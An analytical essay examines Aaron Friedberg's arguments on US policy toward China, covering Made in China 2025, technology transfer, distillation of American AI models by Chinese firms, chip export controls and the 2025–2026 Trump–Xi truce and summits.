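The government had been planning for technological independence long before it announced Made in China 2025 in 2015. A fifteen-year science plan of 2006 promoted "indigenous innovation", but the early results were disappointing. In 2012 a Chinese vice premier wrote that the country's capacity for such innovation was weak and its industrial technology "at a low level". Tobin (2025), in testimony to Congress's advisers on China, described the 2015 plan as only a small, visible part of a strategy spanning decades.

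Those advisers are the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), on which Friedberg has served. Its 2025 chapter on Chinese industry, USCC's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, gives the plan's ten sectors:

- information technology and semiconductors
- computer-controlled machine tools and robotics
- aerospace
- ships and offshore engineering equipment
- railway equipment
- electric and other energy-saving vehicles
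- electrical equipment
- farm machinery
- new materials
- biopharmaceuticals and advanced medical devices

The planners set targets for Chinese firms' market share and for how much of the production should take place in China. Officials at China's industry ministry have insisted that the targets were never official policy, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Made in China 2025*. The German research institute MERICS argued that officials passed them to companies in internal or semi-official documents to avoid openly breaking WTO rules.

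The amount spent is also hard to determine. Menaldo and Wittstock describe a ten-year plan worth $300 billion, while Tobin cites an estimate that China spent $248 billion on all industrial policy in a single year. Support has included tax breaks, cheap credit and land, large government orders, and state purchases of shares in private firms. Officials chose 30 pilot cities for the plan, and the number of national high-tech zones grew from about 50 in 2009 to 173 in 2022.

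The USCC thinks China's advantage lies in spreading this support over many connected industries at once. Chinese electric car makers could draw on a large car industry and on companies that already made lithium batteries for consumer electronics. BYD, now a leading maker of electric cars, started out making batteries for mobile phones. Electric cars then created demand for better batteries and for the laser sensors that help machines navigate, and makers of other autonomous machines can use those sensors too.

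The USCC concludes that China has reached many of the Made in China 2025 targets and now leads global innovation in many of the chosen sectors. Congress created the commission to look for dangers from China, but an outside scholar came to a similar view. Chan (2025) told the commission that China had made progress in most of the sectors, including telecoms equipment, industrial robotics, high-speed rail and clean energy. In The Wire China's *Kyle Chan on What We Need to Know About China's Industrial Policy* (2025), Chan says Brazil and Indonesia now want Chinese manufacturers to build factories there and perhaps share technology, which is roughly what China once asked of the West.

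The plan was less successful at ending China's dependence on foreign companies. The USCC says companies in the United States and other advanced economies still do most of the product design and make most of the specialized high-end components. Semiconductors are a particular weakness. In November 2026, Chinese AI developers were still looking for ways around a shortage of computing power, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

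The subsidies also led to much waste. Companies built far more capacity than the market needed, then repeatedly cut prices to survive. The firms that do survive, such as BYD, are usually formidable competitors abroad, so the overcapacity is a drawback of the policy but also part of how it works. Meanwhile the rest of the economy has remained weak, and the USCC describes a "two-speed economy". It's unclear how much of the success is due to the plan. China was already the world's largest manufacturer in 2015, and some of these industries would have grown without it.

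### How much of the strength came from abroad?

For the period up to about 2010, Friedberg has good evidence that engagement strengthened China. In his essay on globalization, he cites the economist Richard Baldwin, who calculates that China's share of world manufacturing rose from 3 percent in 1990 to more than 18 percent in 2010. Baldwin says foreign firms fuelled this growth by "bringing factories and jobs to China".

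It's weaker for the years since. Foreign-owned factories made 46 percent of China's exports in 2014 but only 27 percent in 2024, according to the USCC. Chinese companies had learned a lot from foreigners by then, but they were also spending heavily on their own research. Menaldo and Wittstock report that China accounted for 24 percent of the world's research and development spending in 2017, and that Huawei held the largest collection of essential patents for 5G mobile networks. They also point to China's millions of skilled technicians in precision manufacturing.

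Nobody has neatly separated the foreign and domestic contributions to China's rise, and I doubt anyone could, because each made the other more useful. A partner without good engineers learns little from a joint venture. Foreign technology probably mattered most at the start of an industry, when Chinese firms had little to build on, and domestic investment and skill mattered more as those firms approached the technological frontier.

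In Minnich's data, strategically important industries account for 85 percent of the growth in China's demands after 2002, which supports Friedberg's view that the Party was pursuing power. But the data also show that China could not simply take the technology it wanted. It introduced 29 ownership restrictions in civil aircraft manufacturing and 24 in cars, compared with seven in batteries and none in semiconductor-related products, though chips are at least as important strategically.

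Minnich explains the difference by which side depended more on the other. A company that wants to sell cars to Chinese drivers has to accept China's terms, but one that ships parts to China for assembly and sells the finished goods in America controls access to the customers, and China needs it for jobs and exports. China was more than twice as likely to make formal demands in the strategic industries that depended least on this assembly trade as in those that depended on it most.

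This supports Friedberg's argument that the West had leverage it did not use, since foreign firms could limit China's demands where they controlled the customers. It also makes the Party look less powerful than Tobin's account suggests. But Minnich counted only published central government rules. He left out local rules and informal pressure because he had no systematic way to measure them, so companies may still have felt pressure to hand over chip technology even though his count for semiconductors was zero.

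Menaldo and Wittstock, political scientists at the University of Washington, think the complaint is overblown. They argue that China did what earlier industrializing countries had done, that most transfers were lawful and voluntary, and that American companies made large profits. American firms were collecting record royalties from China and kept investing there even though they knew the terms. ITIF, a Washington think tank, adds in *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026) that American firms in China sold 70 percent of their 2023 output there, worth $441 billion. If they left, Chinese companies would take those sales. ITIF also grants that some American investments trained engineers who now compete with American businesses.

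I find their case persuasive about the profits of the firms that took part, but less so about everyone else. A company may agree to train a future competitor because it expects its rivals to agree if it refuses, and their free choices can leave them all worse off. AMSC's workers did not agree to anything. Tobin cites an estimate that the growing trade deficit with China led to the loss of 3.7 million American manufacturing jobs between 2001 and 2018, but that figure measures the effect of trade as a whole, and technology transfer accounts for an unknown part of it.

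More fundamentally, Menaldo and Wittstock disagree with Friedberg about which effects to count. They ask whether Americans gained in absolute terms and say they are agnostic about the danger to national security, which is Friedberg's main concern. Both sides could be right, because a deal can make both countries richer and still narrow the military gap between them.

Friedberg is also more cautious about what governments could have prevented than his harshest passages suggest. In the essay he accepts that, over the long run, technology seems to spread from the leading power to its rivals whatever anyone does. He thinks governments can slow this spread, but that liberal ones will find it hard because they believe in openness and powerful companies profit from it.

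### Copying AI models

The newest argument about technology transfer is about distillation, in which developers train one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and they consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data.

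The agencies list OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5, so GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1.

Reuters found evidence of the practice in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice is appealing because a team can pay for one expensive answer and then use it repeatedly.

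Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July 2026. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and developers worldwide use it, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. The Chinese government encourages the technique in its documents without telling companies to copy American models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models. This is hardly comparable, because the makers of open models release them for others to use.

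The two sides disagree most about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of tokens copied doesn't show how much the copied text improved the companies' models. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers who use it still need computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave Chinese developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

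## What Friedberg recommends, and what has happened since

Friedberg thinks governments can slow the spread of technology to China but can't stop it, so he plans for a long competition. In the last chapter of *Getting China Wrong* he proposes four lines of policy: preparing the public for a long rivalry, cutting some economic ties, strengthening deterrence, and competing openly over ideas.

### The four lines of policy

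Friedberg told Barboza that political mobilization was the highest priority. He wants democratic leaders to admit to their publics that the old policies failed and explain how, without looking for people to blame. He also wants them to make clear that the root of the problem is the Party's system of rule, not the Chinese people.

Friedberg called economic disengagement perhaps the most difficult part. Under partial disengagement, governments would screen Chinese investment more strictly and tighten controls on exports of sensitive goods and technology. They would also rebuild supply chains so that the democracies no longer depended on China for critical materials, protective medical equipment or anything else they might need in a military emergency. Companies would rely less on China for sales and manufacturing. Friedberg told Lindsay that China was already pursuing its own decoupling, in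 which other countries stay open to its exports and supply it with technology and capital while it closes itself off. He called the result "an asymmetric form of dependence".

On deterrence, his immediate concern is Taiwan. When he spoke to Barboza in 2022, he had just visited the American military's Indo-Pacific command, where people were very worried about a war in the near term. He wants to keep Xi from a miscalculation like Vladimir Putin's in Ukraine. Over the longer term, he thinks the United States and its allies have to keep a favourable military balance and have been losing ground. In *Aaron Friedberg* (Conversations with Bill Kristol, 2025), he said that China had spent two decades building relatively cheap weapons to use against expensive American ships and aircraft, and that he had met nobody who thought the Pentagon had solved the problem. In *Aaron Friedberg on the Iran War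 and the View from Beijing* (Conversations with Bill Kristol, 2026), he proposed an American-backed coalition of European and Asian democracies, though not necessarily a formal alliance.

Discursive struggle is the Party's term for competition between political narratives. Friedberg wants the democracies to argue openly that theirs is the better form of government, to govern well enough to be believed, and to be blunt about the failings of China's system. He wants this message to reach the developing world, where China offers a model of authoritarian politics and controlled markets. He also wants it to reach China's own population, because he thinks a party that never faces a real election is insecure about its legitimacy, and that the democracies should exploit that insecurity.

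### Is this containment under another name?

Friedberg expects opponents to dismiss such measures with labels. According to Paul Heer's review in The National Interest, Friedberg complains of a "lexicon of strategic paralysis", phrases such as "new Cold War", "containment", "decoupling" (the separation of two economies) and "regime change". He argues that people use them to rule out a change of policy by presuming that it would fail.

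Heer answers that Friedberg's programme would essentially promote all four. Friedberg says containment isn't feasible but wants the democracies to "offset and neutralize" China's growing ability to impose its will on them. Friedberg objects that the Party uses economic policy to gain power over the United States, but proposes that the United States do much the same to China. He also recommends making Chinese citizens more aware of their government's failings so that the Party feels more pressure from within. This reminds Heer of Trump administration officials who seemed to encourage the Chinese people to overthrow their rulers.

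Heer worries more about the security dilemma. He points out that Beijing is pursuing the same four-part strategy against the United States by preparing for a long struggle, decoupling selectively, building up its military and diplomatic leverage, and advertising the benefits of socialism. Friedberg writes that China's leaders have trapped themselves in a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Heer thinks he overlooks the possibility that American leaders are doing the same.

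Friedberg told Lindsay that complete economic decoupling was neither possible nor desirable, though a major war could bring it about. He also accepts that hostility can feed on itself. In the interview with Barboza, he warned of "irrational animosity" and said the last thing anyone should want was for American political parties to compete to propose the most extreme policies. But he told Lindsay that he worried more about under-reaction. Chinese Communist Party leaders say that the West is declining, and if they believe it, they may underestimate how firmly the United States would respond to an attack.

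Friedberg's reply is less convincing on containment and regime change. A selective policy can still be containment, since Western Europe bought Soviet gas during the Cold War. He also traces the rivalry to the nature of China's regime, and sees "little prospect of a stable and mutually satisfactory accommodation" with it. If that is right, only a different regime could end the rivalry, and China's leaders will draw this conclusion whether or not he intends it.

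Friedberg also doesn't say how much disengagement would be enough, or what Chinese conduct would justify easing it. Heer notes that he is unsure even of China's goal, which he describes sometimes as global preponderance and sometimes only as "an extended sphere of influence". Countering the first would take a far more ambitious strategy than countering the second. Friedberg's main complaint about engagement was that nobody checked whether the gamble was working, and his own programme needs the same kind of check.

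Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, proposes what he calls a "Goldilocks solution" between containment and full cooperation. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026) estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. He would cut ties completely in a few areas, including the most advanced AI chips, the ingredients of fentanyl, and university places for Chinese military and intelligence officers. Elsewhere he would have the United States keep trading with China, and perhaps trade more.

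McFaul's position is closer to Friedberg's than the label suggests, because both men reject total decoupling and would restrict chips. They differ more on how trade affects peace. McFaul argues that a China independent of the American economy would have less to lose by invading Taiwan. If he is right, Friedberg's economic proposals could weaken the deterrence he wants to strengthen. But mutual dependence also gives China leverage, as the United States discovered in 2025.

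### Tariffs, rare earths and a truce

Friedberg largely approved of American policy between 2017 and 2024. In a September 2025 interview on Conversations with Bill Kristol, he praised Donald Trump's first administration for breaking with conventional wisdom on China, though he found its efforts sporadic. He thought Joe Biden's administration was more systematic and worked harder with allies, but perhaps moved too slowly. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that since 2022 the United States has blocked exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

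Trump began his second term with steep tariffs. In April 2025 China retaliated by requiring licences to export several rare earths, which car and semiconductor manufacturers need. The disruption threatened production in American and European factories. China tightened these controls in October. Later that month Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. Trump lowered tariffs, while China promised to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, resume buying soybeans and pause its rare-earth controls. Both sides suspended some other export restrictions.

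Friedberg thinks China's rare-earth controls forced Washington to back down. In his March 2026 interview on Conversations with Bill Kristol, he called them a "magic weapon" and said the episode must have looked to Beijing like "proof of concept". He had warned about dependence on Chinese rare earths in 2022, so he can fairly claim that events have supported his warning.

They also exposed a gap in his programme. He lists export controls and new supply chains as parts of the same policy, without saying which should come first. The United States restricted China's access to chips years before it had another source of rare earths, so it could not quickly replace Chinese supplies when China retaliated. Friedberg said in May 2026 that both the Biden and Trump administrations had started investing in alternative supplies, but that developing them would take a long time. Heer could also cite the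 episode, since China's restrictions came in response to American pressure. But China could respond this way only because it already had the leverage, which Friedberg says its leaders had worked to obtain.

### The argument over chips

Friedberg's fullest comments on AI concern export controls. He told Kristol in 2025 that computing power was the choke point for Chinese AI. The United States could restrict it, he said, because American companies designed the best chips and much of the machinery for making them relied on American intellectual property. Companies had weakened the controls by designing chips that fell just below the performance limits.

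The second Trump administration loosened the controls further by allowing Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H20 model to China in return for a share of the revenue. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American chips and pay for more American research. Friedberg granted that there was a case for this but called the hope of continued dependence misguided. The Chinese government had already put hundreds of billions of dollars into self-reliance, and it could buy American chips while it learned to make its own. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20. Friedberg suspected that Beijing wanted Nvidia to lobby Washington for permission to sell a better chip.

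By mid-2026 the administration had also lifted controls on a more powerful chip, the H200. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) supports Friedberg's account of Chinese strategy. Chinese officials had told data centres to buy more than half their chips from domestic producers, while considering letting companies import H200s for advanced AI research. China still badly needed foreign chips. Huawei expected to make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, with a combined computing capacity less than 1 percent of what its American competitors produced.

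Export controls affect the Chinese military's use of AI, but unevenly. Bresnick describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. It found that the armed forces wanted AI to identify targets, coordinate drone swarms and help commanders make decisions, and that they sought American chips to run it. Yet some of these uses, especially image recognition, don't require advanced chips, and smugglers get around the controls. Bresnick therefore treats the controls as a way to gain time, roughly as Friedberg does.

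McFaul concedes that the controls led the Party to spend more on its own chip industry. Bresnick thinks stricter controls would add little to that effort now, because China's leaders identified the weakness more than a decade ago and expect Washington to cut off their supply at any time. How much China gained from the loosening is less clear. By June 2026 its government had still not approved imports of the H200, although companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba were using advanced American chips in data centres outside China.

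### A Manhattan Project for AI

While Friedberg was a member, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed a much more ambitious AI policy. The commission's *Former Commission Members* page lists him for the 2022, 2023 and 2024 annual reports. In the 2024 report, the commissioners urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at every kind of mental task. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of 32 recommendations.

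Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission gave no specific investment plan. Commissioner Jacob Helberg justified the proposal by telling them that China was "racing towards AGI". China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that goal is broader than building AGI and isn't evidence of a crash programme to do so. The proposal still had advocates on the commission in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed commissioners Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken about it. By then the Trump administration and Congress favoured light regulation of AI.

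This was the commission's position, and Friedberg's membership doesn't show that he shared it. In the 2025 interview he argued for slowing China's progress in AI by restricting its access to chips. A government could do that without building AGI itself, and one that did try to build AGI would still have to decide what to sell to China.

### "I don't think we currently have a strategy"

By the end of 2025 the truce had affected more than tariffs. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reported that the administration had effectively stopped taking new competitive measures against China and had held back from punishing Chinese cyberespionage. Congress, by contrast, expanded the rules on American investment abroad and wrote them into law. In *America’s Self-Defeating China Strategy*, Brainard (2025) argued that Trump had abandoned both his own first-term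 direction and Biden's policy.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, in *Aaron Friedberg on Fallout from the China Summit* (2026), an episode of Conversations with Bill Kristol, Friedberg said that Trump had negotiated poorly from a weak position. "I don't think we currently have a strategy," he said, "or if we do, I could not tell you what it consists of." He said China was pursuing a long-term plan to increase its power, while Trump wanted to announce sales of soybeans and Boeing jets. According to the American account of the meeting, China agreed only to discuss US concerns about rare earths.

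Taiwan troubled Friedberg most. On the flight home, Trump suggested that he might use a pending arms sale to the island as a bargaining chip with Xi. In 1982 Ronald Reagan had promised Taiwan, in one of the Six Assurances, that the United States would not negotiate with Beijing over such sales. Friedberg said Trump had broken that promise, but did not expect him to cancel the sale, at least not right away. He also feared that allies would be less willing to enforce export controls if they thought Washington was giving up on them.

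The administration had done little for the other parts of his programme. In September 2025 Friedberg could not name a senior official who was leading a tough policy towards China, let alone preparing the public for a long rivalry. In March 2026 he complained that the National Security Strategy published late in 2025 did not mention liberal democracy or human rights, so the United States was hardly waging a discursive struggle. In *When Xi Meets Trump, He Should Say Thank You*, McFaul (2026) noted that people in many traditional US allies now viewed China more favourably. That may be due more to Trump's foreign policy than to the appeal of the Party's model, but it makes Friedberg's discursive struggle harder to win.

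He did not think the United States had given up competing. Military programmes for the Pacific were continuing, the Asian alliances were intact, and he saw no sign that China was about to attack Taiwan.

A speaker on the Sinica Podcast's *Constructive Strategic Stability* judged the summit more kindly and thought its good tone mattered more than the shortage of agreements. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’)* made a more substantial case against Friedberg's approach, arguing that American hostility had never amounted to a coherent strategy and had not stopped China from improving its position. Hobbling or transforming China had proved "beyond our capacity". Friedberg agrees that the United States cannot transform China, but he would say it has never tried hard enough for long enough to know whether it can hobble China.

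### Shenzhen, November 2026

Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. In November Trump flew to Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, found few concrete gains for the United States. China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for the year but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated.

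Meanwhile, American policy on chips had become stricter again. Earlier that month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an ally of Trump, had resigned over the revelation of an affair with a woman who, according to AsiaOne, American intelligence believes is a Chinese spy. Nvidia has since reinstated him. After the resignation, the administration began closing loopholes. Under a rule that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, companies need licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data-centre operators also need licences to offer Chinese clients large amounts of computing power, which addresses the offshore access that Bresnick had described. Friedberg had called for tighter controls of this kind as part of a steady policy, but the United States adopted these after a scandal and during a détente.

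The year after the truce offers a rough test of Heer's argument. If American pressure hardens Chinese policy, a softer American line should have brought some restraint. Ratner (2026), in *Trump’s strategy of accommodation with China is a historic mistake*, argued that it would not, and so far there is little sign of restraint. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) describes a Chinese leadership more interested in building its long-term position than in breakthroughs with Trump. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese had learned to carry out their promises "step by step". Holding concessions back gives them leverage if Washington turns tougher.

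It is a poor test, though, because the softer line was brief and inconsistent. Trump had raised tariffs before he lowered them, and members of Congress kept pressing for new restrictions. Friedberg suspected in May that China's leaders could hardly believe their luck and did not expect it to last. Leaders who thought so would keep preparing for the next round of American pressure, whether ambition drove them, as Friedberg believes, or they were reacting to American hostility, as Heer believes.
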